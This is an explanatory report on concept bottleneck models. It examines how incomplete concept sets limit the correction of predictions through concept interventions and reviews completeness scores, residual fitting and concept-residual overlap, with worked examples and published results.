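# Incomplete concept sets and the limit on correcting models through concept interventions

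## How concept bottleneck models work and what correcting a concept does

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine learning model that predicts in two stages. It first estimates whether an input has certain human-understandable properties, called concepts, such as "has a striped wing". It then computes its answer from those estimates alone. The concepts for which the model has names and training labels make up its concept set. Most neural networks have no such middle stage and go from input to answer through layers of numbers that nobody has named. Researchers call these networks black-box models.

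Classifiers of this kind existed for faces and animals by 2009, before the current name was coined, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks, mainly because it lets a person correct the concepts the model predicts. For example, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite the value for that one concept and get a new prediction. The literature has grown quickly since then, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on such models.

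### From photograph to label

Suppose a model has to tell two bird species, A and B, apart in photographs. (The species and the numbers here are invented.) The first part of the model, the concept detector g, turns a photograph x into one number per concept. The second part, the label predictor f, turns those numbers into a species, so the whole model is f(g(x)). Almost any image network can serve as the detector. Koh and colleagues resized one of its layers to have one unit per concept and added a training penalty for mismatches between each unit and its concept. The label predictor is usually small, and for birds Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer.

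Let there be two concepts, "striped wing" and "hooked bill", and let the detector output 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The label predictor computes a score,

−3 + 4 × (striped wing) + 2 × (hooked bill),

which comes to −0.8. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 31% for species A, so the model answers B. Nothing else in the photograph can affect the answer except by moving one of those two numbers. That restriction is the bottleneck.

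Training requires examples that carry both the right label and the right concept values. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits the detector on photographs and true concept values, and separately fits the label predictor on true concept values and true labels. The label predictor first meets the detector's outputs when the finished model is in use.
- Sequential training fits the detector first and then fits the label predictor on the detector's outputs, mistakes included.
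- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. As λ falls towards zero the model turns into a black box, and as λ grows very large it approaches the sequential model.

Joint training therefore lets the concept outputs drift towards whatever helps the label, and λ sets how far.

The detector's outputs can also pass to the label predictor in different forms. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) distinguish soft concepts, which keep the probability (such as 0.1 or 0.9), from hard ones, which round it to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. As a compromise, they also tried using the probabilities to sample several sets of 0s and 1s, then averaging the resulting predictions. Soft concepts tend to give better accuracy, partly because the exact probability can carry information beyond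 the concept's true value, an effect researchers call leakage.

### One correction, step by step

A person looks at the photograph and sees that the wing is striped, which the detector missed. She changes the value for the striped wing from 0.1 to 1 and leaves the 0.9 for the bill alone. The label predictor runs again on the new values. The score rises to 2.8 and the probability of species A rises to 94%, so the answer changes from B to A. The correction doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no effect on how the model processes the next photograph.

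This operation is a concept intervention, or correction. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, write it with a mask μ that is 1 for each concept the person corrects and 0 for the rest. The label predictor then receives, for each concept,

μ × (true value) + (1 − μ) × (predicted value).

When μ is 1 everywhere, the result is a full correction, in which every named concept has its true value. The standard plot in this literature is the intervention curve, which shows accuracy against the number or share of concepts corrected.

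Two practical details matter for reading such curves. Some models pass on unbounded scores (logits) instead of probabilities, and no logit corresponds exactly to "true", so Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of that concept's training values if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent, which they called ad hoc. They also corrected related bird concepts in groups. All the wing-colour concepts change together, for example, because someone who reports a red wing has also answered the questions about black and brown wings.

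Correcting a concept changes only a value inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee. Swelling may not cause arthritis, but giving the model the correct value for swelling can still improve its prediction because the two are correlated. A person can also enter a concept before the model makes a mistake. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that a radiologist could enter "bone spurs present" as a hint before the model has processed the image. Changing the image itself is different from correcting a concept. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe a user who digitally enhances the dots on a skin lesion until the detector picks them up, which they call manipulation.

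A model-wide edit applies to every photograph the model sees. If an expert decides that striped wings are no evidence for species A, she can change their weight in that species' score from 4 to 0. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) developed edits of this kind in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* because correcting one prediction doesn't stop a model that has learned a spurious association from repeating the error on other inputs.

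### The first results, on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was grading the severity of arthritis from 36,369 knee X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 3, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was naming the species of a bird in a photograph. Before any correction the models made these errors:

| Model | Knee X-rays (root mean square error) | Birds (wrong species) |
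|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black-box model | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee task. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points, and the joint model came closest to the black box.

An automatic procedure then replaced the predicted concept values with the recorded true ones, always in the same order for the knees. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, well below the black-box model's. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, although it had been slightly the worst of the three before the corrections. This is probably because its label predictor was trained on true concept values, which a full correction supplies.

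Correcting concepts can also make predictions slightly worse, as it did for one joint knee model with a very small λ (0.01), whose concept outputs matched the true concepts poorly. Corrections also had less effect when a linear label predictor replaced the three-layer one, even though accuracy before correction was similar, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

For birds, the gains were substantial but took more corrections, because the procedure picked concept groups at random and many were irrelevant to the photograph. Independent models again improved the most. A joint model that passed on probabilities instead of logits had a higher error before correction (22.4% against 19.9%) but improved more with correction, so the form of the concept values also affects how well correction works.

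Shin and colleagues later measured how much the order of corrections matters. To halve the species error, they had to correct 43 individual concepts when choosing at random, but only 12 when starting with those the detector was least certain about. When they corrected concepts in groups, they needed 11 of the 28 groups at random and 7 by uncertainty. They also found that a single wrong concept was associated with a 25% rise in species error. Koh and colleagues' detectors got only about 3% of bird concepts wrong, but with 112 concepts per bird, that still means three or four mistakes in an average photograph. Together, these findings help explain why correcting concepts could reduce species error so much.

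These experiments established that true concept values can improve predictions, but they did not test people making the corrections. The procedure always used the true values, so it made none of the errors a radiologist might make in reading an X-ray. Koh and colleagues wrote that showing a real benefit from a radiologist working with the model would take careful human studies. The knee task was also favourable because radiologists use those same concepts when they assign the grade.

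### Three sources of a wrong label

Because the model has two stages, users can ask which one caused an error. Knab and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a living room that a model labels "bedroom". The detector may have reported a bed that is not there, or it may have detected every concept correctly and the label predictor may have produced the wrong label from them.

In the bird example, the detector missed the stripe, and correcting that concept fixed the error directly. Suppose instead that the label predictor had learned a weight of 0.5 for striped wings instead of the correct 4. With both concepts at their true value of 1, the score would be −0.5, and the model would still answer B. Correcting concepts cannot help here because both are already correct. Fixing this error requires retraining the label predictor or making a model-wide edit.

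A model can also be wrong because its concept set is incomplete. Suppose that some birds of species B also have striped wings and hooked bills, and that only a red throat distinguishes them from species A, but the concept set doesn't include throat color. Even if the detector is perfect and the label predictor is as good as its inputs allow, the model will still answer A for such a bird, with 95% confidence after a full correction. A user can get the right answer only by entering a false value for a concept that was right.

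A CBM assumes that the label is independent of the input given the concepts, as Knab and colleagues formally state it. Once the concept values are known, the input provides no more information about the label. Koh and colleagues recognized that real concept sets might be incomplete and suggested adding a direct connection from input to label, but they warned that this would make it hard to intervene cleanly on a single concept. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept sets are the normal case in practice, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every property a task will need. The rest of this report is about errors whose cause is not described by any concept in the set.

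### The bird and animal datasets

Much of the evidence comes from two image collections, one of birds and one of animals. Skirzyński and colleagues found that, of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models, 72 used the bird collection and 22 used the animal collection.

The bird collection, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers marked each photograph for 312 attributes but sometimes disagreed, for example on whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left the 112 concepts, in 28 groups, that most later work uses. The animal collection, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85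 concepts, and all images of the same kind also share the same concept values.

Because each species has its own list, the true concept values identify the label exactly. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, confirmed this with a linear classifier that saw only the true values and scored 100% on both collections. To study missing concepts, researchers have to remove some:

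- The reduced CUB, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps a quarter of the concept groups. That leaves 22 concepts in seven groups: bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern.
- The reduced AwA2 comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. It keeps nine concepts: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary.

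Both reduced versions keep all the images and labels. A label predictor whose only input is the nine remaining concepts cannot distinguish two animals that have the same values for all nine.

The full CUB is complete, however, only in the sense that its species-wide concept values identify the species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these values matched the annotators' marks for individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on just 84% when they used only the highest-certainty annotations. Causes of the disagreement include legs or tails that are out of view, females whose plumage differs from the majority's, and annotation errors. The best classifier they trained on the individual annotations named the right species only 37.5% of the time. They do not treat that as a ceiling, since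 a single worker annotated each photograph and the marks are noisy.

A "true" concept value on CUB usually means what is typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows it. Correcting a concept with such a value therefore gives the model some information about the species as well as about the individual bird. Koh and colleagues limited the problem by setting concepts to 0 when the relevant body part was out of view, but still described their bird results as optimistic. Intervention curves on CUB probably overstate what a person could achieve from the photograph alone. The knee X-rays are better in this respect, because radiologists recorded concepts for each knee and two knees with the same grade can have different values.

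## Scoring how much of the label a concept set captures

Throat colour was clearly missing from the invented bird example, but real concept sets come without a list of what they leave out, so researchers estimate the gap from how well the concepts predict the label. The usual starting point is the completeness score, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They designed it to test whether a handful of concepts could explain an ordinary trained black-box network, but it also applies to CBMs.

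### The completeness score term by term

Yeh and colleagues split a trained network into two parts. The first part turns the input into a layer of activations, which are unnamed internal numbers, and the second part, h, turns those activations into a label. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations. An input's concept score measures how strongly its activations point in that direction, and scores below a threshold become zero. Each patch of an image gets its own set of scores.

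The completeness score η is then

η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance).

- A_model is the accuracy of the whole network on validation data.
- A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. Subtracting it gives concepts that carry no information a score of 0.
- A_concepts is the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the concept scores alone. Formally, it is the highest value, over all possible maps g, of the probability that h(g(concept scores)) gives the right label. The map g turns concept scores back into activations, which h can read.

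In a new version of the two-species example, A and B are equally common. Every A has a striped wing and a hooked bill, as do half of the Bs, and only the red throat distinguishes those Bs from As. A network that uses the throat gets every photograph right. Someone who knows only the wing and the bill does best by answering A whenever both are present, which is wrong for a quarter of all birds. The score is (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.5. With 200 equally common species, the same accuracies would give about 0.75, because chance accuracy would be only 0.5%.

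Nobody can try every map g, so Yeh and colleagues trained one, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units that took the concept scores and produced a full set of activations, while h stayed frozen. They reused h instead of training a new classifier on the concept scores so that the completeness score would reflect the particular network under study, and because training only g takes much less computation.

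However, the numerator depends on the particular network only if g has limited flexibility. A flexible enough g could learn the best label for each pattern of concept scores and then produce activations that h maps to that label. The numerator would then depend only on how well the concept scores predict the label, and not on the network's later layers.

### What one missing concept can cost

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the score with a label that depends on every concept at once. The input is m independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each bit is a concept. The label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1 and 0 otherwise.

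Suppose m is 3 and we know that the first two bits are 1 and 0. The label is then 1 if the third bit is 0, and 0 if it is 1. Both are equally likely, so the best guess is right half the time, the same as chance, and the score is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. If we also know the third bit, the label is certain and the score is 1. For any m, the score stays at 0 until we know all m bits, so knowing 99 bits out of 100 gives the same score as knowing none.

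The example shows that we can't judge how much of the label a concept set captures by the set's size or by the share of relevant concepts it contains. Real labels are rarely this extreme, since concepts tend to overlap and most of them help predict the label a little on their own.

Testing concepts one at a time doesn't show how much of the label a set captures. A popular earlier method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), shifts an input's activations slightly in a concept's direction and counts how often the score for a class rises. In the XOR example, changing a bit from 0 to 1 raises the output when the other bits contain an even number of 1s and lowers it when they contain an odd number. The average effect is zero, so TCAV might miss a bit that is needed to predict the label. Yeh and colleagues also point out that ten concepts could all have high TCAV scores and still explain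 little of what the network does.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* that, under simplifying assumptions, TCAV measures how necessary a concept is for a prediction, whereas completeness measures how sufficient it is. For example, being a cat is necessary for being a Persian cat but not sufficient, since the cat could be another breed.

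Once a set has a high score, a user may want to know which concepts contribute most. For this, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and call the result ConceptSHAP. Imagine adding the concepts to an empty set one by one, in every possible order. A concept's share is the average rise in η at the moment it joins:

s_i = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with concept i) − η(S)],

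where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out concept i. The shares add up to the score of the full set, and a concept that never changes the score gets nothing.

When the label is the XOR of m bits, only the last bit added raises the score. Each bit comes last in 1/m of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/m. With ten bits that is 0.1 each, even though removing any one of them reduces the score to zero. A small share therefore doesn't mean that a concept is dispensable. ConceptSHAP also can't identify a concept missing from the set. If one of the ten bits is missing, the other nine get zero.

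### The model's behaviour and the true label

Researchers use "completeness" to mean either that a concept set accounts for what a particular model does or that it captures what the input reveals about the true label. The score of Yeh and colleagues mixes the two, because it uses true labels to measure accuracy but divides by the accuracy of a particular model. If a network and the predictions from the concepts are each right on 90% of inputs but never wrong on the same input, the score is 1 even though the two disagree on a fifth of inputs.

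The first property is cleaner to measure without the true label, so Feng and colleagues replace the label with the model's own output. In their example, someone who wants to know how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decisions doesn't need to know whether the applicant later repaid. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a "model completeness error", which is the average gap between the model's outputs and the best approximation of them by a function of the concepts. The paper also proves an upper bound on this error for concepts found automatically inside a network. If a decoder can rebuild the original activations from the concepts with little error, and the later layers don't amplify small changes too much, then the concepts must be enough to nearly reproduce the model's outputs.

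A strict CBM has the first property by design, even if its answers are poor. The second property determines whether correcting the concepts will produce the right answer, and the rest of this report uses "complete" in this second sense.

Espinosa Zarlenga writes the condition as I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0, where Y is the label, X the input and C the true concept values. The quantity is called conditional mutual information, and it equals

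I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C),

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows every concept. The second is what remains after that person has also examined the input. If the difference is zero, the input has nothing to add. This is the independence assumption behind CBMs in another form.

In the bird example, three quarters of the birds have both a striped wing and a hooked bill, and a third of those belong to species B. That leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the species of each such bird and none for the rest, or 0.69 bits on average. Seeing the throat removes all of this uncertainty, so I(Y;X|C) is 0.69 bits, compared with the 1 bit of uncertainty about the species before any features are known. In the XOR example with one input missing, I(Y;X|C) is the full 1 bit.

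A complete concept set need not make the label certain. If two radiologists would grade the same X-ray differently, some uncertainty about the grade remains even with the full image. The concepts are complete if they leave no more uncertainty than the image does.

A completeness score of 1 is also a weaker condition than zero conditional information. Suppose the concepts imply a 70% chance of species A, and the rest of the photograph would raise this to 90% for a third of the birds and lower it to 60% for the others. A is the best answer in both cases, so accuracy doesn't change and the score can be 1. But the rest of the photograph still contains information about how likely A is, which matters when deciding whether to ask for a second opinion.

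The information measure is hard to compute for images because it requires knowing how uncertain the best possible predictor would be about the label after seeing the image. Researchers usually compare trained predictors instead, for example by fitting a residual to whatever the concepts miss. Models whose concepts come from a language model still tend to be less accurate than black-box networks, and Espinosa Zarlenga infers from this gap that their concept sets lack information present in the input. That is plausible, although errors in detecting the concepts could also produce a gap.

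### Published scores and what they measure

High scores are common. Yeh and colleagues applied their method to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and four concepts scored 0.97. But they had trained the four directions to make the score high and interpreted them only afterwards, by looking at typical phrases such as "wasting my time". The result shows that four directions are nearly enough to reproduce the network's accuracy, which is easier than finding four properties that a person could have named in advance. (The four published ConceptSHAP shares add up to 0.90, although by definition they should add up to 0.97.)

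*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with concepts that people had named. The researchers collected 2,299 restaurant reviews and had crowdworkers rewrite them to change one aspect at a time, such as from good food to bad, which gave 15,089 texts in all. Other workers marked each text as positive, negative or silent on food, service, ambiance and noise, and rated the review overall from one to five stars. The four aspects had a completeness score above 0.9 for every language model tested, computed with the same kind of two-layer g that Yeh and colleagues used.

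Abraham and colleagues trained each direction to separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that don't. Whether a review mentions the food is weak evidence of whether the writer liked it, so the four numbers probably also carried information about the overall sentiment. The models had been trained to predict that sentiment, and it may well affect most directions in their activations. This leakage raises the completeness score, so the score doesn't show that four aspects nearly determine a restaurant's rating.

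The rewritten reviews also allowed a test of ConceptSHAP, which Abraham and colleagues adapted to predict how a model's output would change after an edit. It did little better than random guessing, if at all, on a measure of whether the predicted change had the right direction. With BERT, a widely used language model, and ratings on a five-star scale, its error was 1.11, compared with 1.00 for random predictions and 0.61 for a simple baseline that looked up a similar review. A high completeness score evidently doesn't guarantee that each concept's share of the score predicts what happens when that concept changes.

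Some papers use the name "completeness score" for a simpler calculation. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that classify graphs or their nodes. Its concepts are clusters of nodes with similar activations, and its completeness score is the accuracy of a decision tree that predicts the label from those clusters. The researchers don't subtract chance accuracy or divide by the network's accuracy.

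| Task | Accuracy from concepts | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Position in a house-shaped pattern (BA-Shapes) | 0.964 | 0.956 |
| The same with two communities (BA-Community) | 0.678 | 0.990 |
| Membership of a grid pattern (BA-Grid) | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| Whether a molecule causes mutations (Mutagenicity) | 0.713 | 0.869 |
| Type of online discussion (REDDIT-BINARY) | 0.967 | 0.899 |

Magister and colleagues read the 0.713 as meaning that the concepts describe 71.3% of the molecule dataset. But with only two classes, guessing would already give about 0.5, and Yeh and colleagues' formula would give roughly 0.58 for the same result. For three of the tasks in the table, that formula would give more than 1, because the decision tree was more accurate than the network. The score also depends on the number of clusters. On BA-Shapes, it was 0.810 with five clusters and 0.964 with ten.

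### Measures that don't use accuracy

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for checking whether concepts are suitable before training a model on them. It is part of a toolkit called CBM-Suite. A vision-language model, which rates how well a text matches an image, compares each image with every concept. The 100 highest scores for each image are converted into proportions that add up to 1, and the measure is the entropy of these proportions, averaged over all images. The entropy is low if a few concepts clearly stand out, which Tapli and colleagues count as good, and reaches its maximum of about 4.61 if all 100 match equally well. A second version averages the scores within each class first.

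Tapli and colleagues compared suitable concepts with terms from Roman law and random strings of letters. Lower scores are better. With a vision-language model called SAIL on ImageNet100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, the suitable concepts scored 3.66, the legal terms 4.50 and the random strings 4.57. On the CUB bird images, the scores were much closer, at 4.31, 4.49 and 4.55. With CLIP, a more common vision-language model, the legal terms scored better on CUB (4.42) than the birds' real attributes (4.46). Tapli and colleagues caution that users must judge a concept set separately for each vision-language model.

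Even when it works, the measure shows how relevant the concepts are but little about whether the set is complete. Two species that both match "striped wing" and "hooked bill" strongly, and no other concepts, would have low entropy but be impossible to tell apart. The measure can help remove unsuitable concepts, but it can't show that a concept such as throat colour is missing.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "output completeness" in yet another sense. It removes concepts from a trained model in order of importance, then restores them, and tracks accuracy throughout. A model does well if its accuracy falls and recovers quickly, which means it relies on a small group of concepts. This measures how a model's reliance is spread across the concepts it has, so it can't replace I(Y;X|C) either. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes judging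 a concept set by how much corrections improve accuracy. That is closer to what a person correcting the model cares about, although a poorly trained label predictor can also make corrections ineffective.

### How the completeness score can mislead

For anyone planning to correct concepts, the most serious problem with the score is that it depends on which concept values are used to compute it. Researchers often use a model's own concept scores, which can contain far more information than the concepts they are named after. Tapli and colleagues built CBMs in which both stages were linear and used random letter strings as concepts. On ImageNet100 these models reached more than 85% accuracy, compared with 91% for a linear classifier trained on the image features. Since chance is 1%, the meaningless concepts would have a completeness score of about 0.93. Two consecutive linear steps amount to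 a single linear classifier, so the strings' meaning made no difference. When they put a non-linear layer in the concept detector, accuracy was about 25 points lower with meaningless concepts than with relevant ones. A person who corrects a concept supplies only its true value, so a score meant to predict the effect of corrections has to use true values too.

The choice of g matters because the score is defined using the best possible map, and a trained one may be worse. For XOR with two bits, a linear g can get at most three of the four combinations right, so the concept set scores only 0.5 even though it is complete. A low score may therefore reflect a weak g, and it is sensible to check by trying a more powerful one.

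However, a more powerful g needs more data. Twenty-two yes-or-no concepts allow about four million combinations, and most datasets contain only a small fraction of them. With few examples, g can memorise the training data. The score is then too high if researchers measure it on those examples, and often too low if they measure it on new ones. The division also makes the score noisier when the reference model is barely better than chance. If the model has 60% accuracy on a two-class task, an error of two percentage points in A_concepts shifts the score by 0.2.

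The score also depends on the reference model. Suppose that concepts allow 70% accuracy on a two-class task. Their score is 0.8 against a reference model with 75% accuracy, but only 0.44 against one with 95% accuracy, although the concepts are the same. A score near 1 can mean that the reference model is poor. Published scores are therefore comparable only when they come with the accuracies used to compute them.

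Finally, an average score can hide a group of examples that the concepts cover badly. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) reports adapted completeness scores of 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for chest X-rays and 0.92 for rotated digits. On the rotated digits, the most common confusion was between 4s and 7s and affected 108 images. The concept labels assumed that every 7 has a diagonal stroke, but many people write that stroke nearly vertically, which gives the 7 almost the same concept values as a 4 with an open top. The concepts are therefore nearly useless for telling these digits apart, despite the overall score of 0.92.

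Yeh and colleagues define a version of the score for each class, which would show if one digit scored lower than the others. It would not isolate the open-topped 4s, because they share a class with ordinary 4s that the concepts describe well. To find such a group, someone has to examine individual errors or already suspect which property is missing.

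## Fitting a residual to find what the concepts miss

Like the completeness score, residual fitting measures the gap between the concepts and a full network, but it does so inside a single model. Researchers predict the label from the concepts, then train a second predictor, the residual, on everything the network has extracted from the input. If accuracy improves, the concepts may have missed something. Checking which predictions the residual changes could also help researchers find a group, like the open-topped 4s, that an average score hides.

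### The hybrid post-hoc CBM, step by step

Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed an early model of this kind, the hybrid post-hoc CBM, in 2022. "Post-hoc" means that they started with a network someone had already trained. They kept its embedding, the list of numbers it computes for each image just before its answer, and built the new model in three steps:

1. Find a direction in the embedding for each concept. They took 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and used the direction perpendicular to the boundary to compute concept scores.
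2. Train a linear label predictor g on the concept scores, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero so that people can read the rest.
3. Freeze the directions and g, then train a linear residual r on the whole embedding.

With f(x) for the embedding and f_C(x) for the concept scores, the third step chooses r to minimise the average of

Loss( g(f_C(x)) + r(f(x)), y ).

Training r leaves g unchanged, so anyone can drop r later and get the concept-only model back. The residual added little on some tasks and a great deal on others:

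| Task | Concepts only | With residual | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday images, 10 classes) | 0.777 | 0.871 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday images, 100 classes) | 0.520 | 0.680 | 0.701 |
| COCO-Stuff (objects in scenes) | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.821 |

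These are accuracies, except for COCO-Stuff (mean average precision) and the skin lesions (area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5). Unsurprisingly, the residual closed most of the gap, because for the CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC images, the "original network" was a linear classifier on the same embedding, and g and r add up to a linear classifier too. The size of the gain is the informative number.

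The gain was largest on CIFAR-100, at 16 percentage points. The model there used 170 general visual concepts, such as "dog", "snow", "stripes" and "blurriness", which Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected were too coarse to separate 100 classes. When they switched to 527 concepts chosen for those classes, accuracy from the concepts alone rose to 0.600 and the residual added only 9 points, as expected if the gain measures information that the concepts miss.

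The residual mostly changed the concept-only model's low-confidence predictions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that, on both CIFAR sets, every prediction it changed had been wrong. A person looking for a missing concept could start with the images whose predictions changed.

The result for birds is harder to explain by missing concepts. The recorded true values of the 112 CUB concepts identify the species perfectly, yet the residual still added 2.2 points. It probably compensated for other weaknesses. With only 100 example images per concept, some directions must have been inaccurate, and the penalty on g may have kept useful weights too small. Since r is trained on the whole embedding, including the concept directions, it can compensate for both.

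As with the completeness score, anyone planning to correct concepts would do better to use a flexible model for g and train it on true concept values. The gain from adding the residual would then estimate the error that remains after every concept is corrected. This requires images with both concept and class labels, which the post-hoc method was designed to avoid.

A small gain from adding a residual can also be misleading because of leakage (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*). If the value for "striped wing" also carries information about throat colour, a residual has little left to add. The concept set then looks complete until someone corrects that value, which removes the extra information.

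### When the residual repeats the concepts

Let C be the concepts, R the residual and Y the label. The information that C and R together provide about the label splits into two parts:

I(Y;C,R) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;R|C).

The second part is what the residual adds once the concepts are known, which the sequential fit above is meant to estimate. However, many later models train the concepts and the residual together, with a label predictor that receives both. The label error is then the same whether information about the wing comes through the concept or the residual, so the residual may carry a copy of the concepts as well as the missing information. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, call this copying concept-residual overlap.

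Accuracy alone can't show whether the residual holds only what the concepts miss. In the bird example, the wing and the bill give 75% accuracy, because half of the Bs share both with the As and differ only in their red throats. Suppose the other Bs have plain throats. Two different models could then reach 100%. In the first, the residual holds only the throat colour, and the label predictor combines it with the wing and the bill. In the second, the residual holds the species itself, and the label predictor ignores the concepts.

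Swapping values between birds separates the two models:

| The residual holds | Unchanged | Concepts from a random bird | Residual from a random bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throat colour | 100% | 69% | 69% |
| The species | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the first model, for example, an A gets the wrong label whenever the borrowed concepts lack the stripe or the hooked bill, which happens one time in four. In the second model, borrowed concepts don't change the label, so correcting them wouldn't change it either.

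Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, proposed both swaps, together with a third test that supplies the true concept values. The expected results depend on the concept set:

- If the set is complete and there is no overlap, random concepts should reduce accuracy to nearly chance, while a random residual should do little harm. With true concepts, the model should match a strict CBM, and any shortfall points to overlap.
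- If the set is useful but incomplete, both swaps should reduce accuracy.
- If the concepts are useless for the task, random concepts should change almost nothing, and a random residual should reduce accuracy to nearly chance.

The second bird model also produces the last pattern, although its concepts are useful. To tell useless concepts from ignored ones, researchers also need the accuracy of a model that predicts from the concepts alone.

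Zabounidis and colleagues built an incomplete concept set from CIFAR-100 by using its 20 broad groups as concepts. Each group contains five classes, so knowing the group allows 20% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing. An ideal residual would hold only a number from one to five identifying the correct class within the group. The model would be right 20% of the time if that number were replaced with a random one, and only 5% of the time if the group were. A residual can therefore be independent of the concepts and still depend on them completely for its meaning.

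Researchers can also measure the overlap between concepts and residual directly, using correlation or mutual information. Mutual information catches non-linear relationships that correlation misses, but Zabounidis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how low either number has to be in practice, so they preferred the swaps. In their own models, the label predictor received true concept values during training, and training on the label error updated the residual but not the concept detector. This keeps extra information out of the concept values, but the residual can still encode those values.

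Zabounidis and colleagues' 2026 paper covers celebrity faces, CIFAR-100, the animal and bird collections and knee X-rays. They found significant overlap between the concepts and the residual in standard models that have one. When they penalised the mutual information between the two during training, the models relied on their concepts again and responded more robustly to corrections, without losing accuracy.

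Sequential fitting makes overlap less likely but doesn't rule it out. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on images in which, for example, every table appeared with a dog, then tested them on tables without dogs. They removed the weight that made "dog" count as evidence for "table" and scaled up the remaining weights. Over ten such tests, this model-wide edit raised accuracy by about 9 points without the residual and 6 points with it. They suggest that the residual still held information about the dog. In a second experiment, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove, and the gains were nearly equal, at 9.9 points without the residual and 9.4 with it.

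### A complete concept set with a busy residual

Some models need a residual even though their concepts are complete, because the label predictor is too simple. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give the example of the XOR of two concepts, which a linear label predictor can't compute. If a residual supplies "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", a linear layer can add them to get the XOR. The model then needs the residual to be accurate, even though the concepts already determine everything in it.

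This also limits how independent researchers can make the two parts. Both helper features depend entirely on the concepts, so a penalty on overlap would penalize them. Debot and Marra argue that such penalties substantially reduce accuracy in models whose label predictors need features like these.

The Sidechannel Independence Score measures how much a model uses its residual. It is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same when the residual is replaced with a value drawn from the residual's distribution over the training data, independently of the input. A score of 1 means that the residual never changes an answer. With 1,000 test inputs, the paper's bound gives a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points (the paper's worked example gives two).

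A model with a low score uses its residual but may not need it. Debot and Marra tested this on a task where models predict the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits, so the set is complete. Even so, models with flexible label predictors used the residual heavily when trained only for accuracy.

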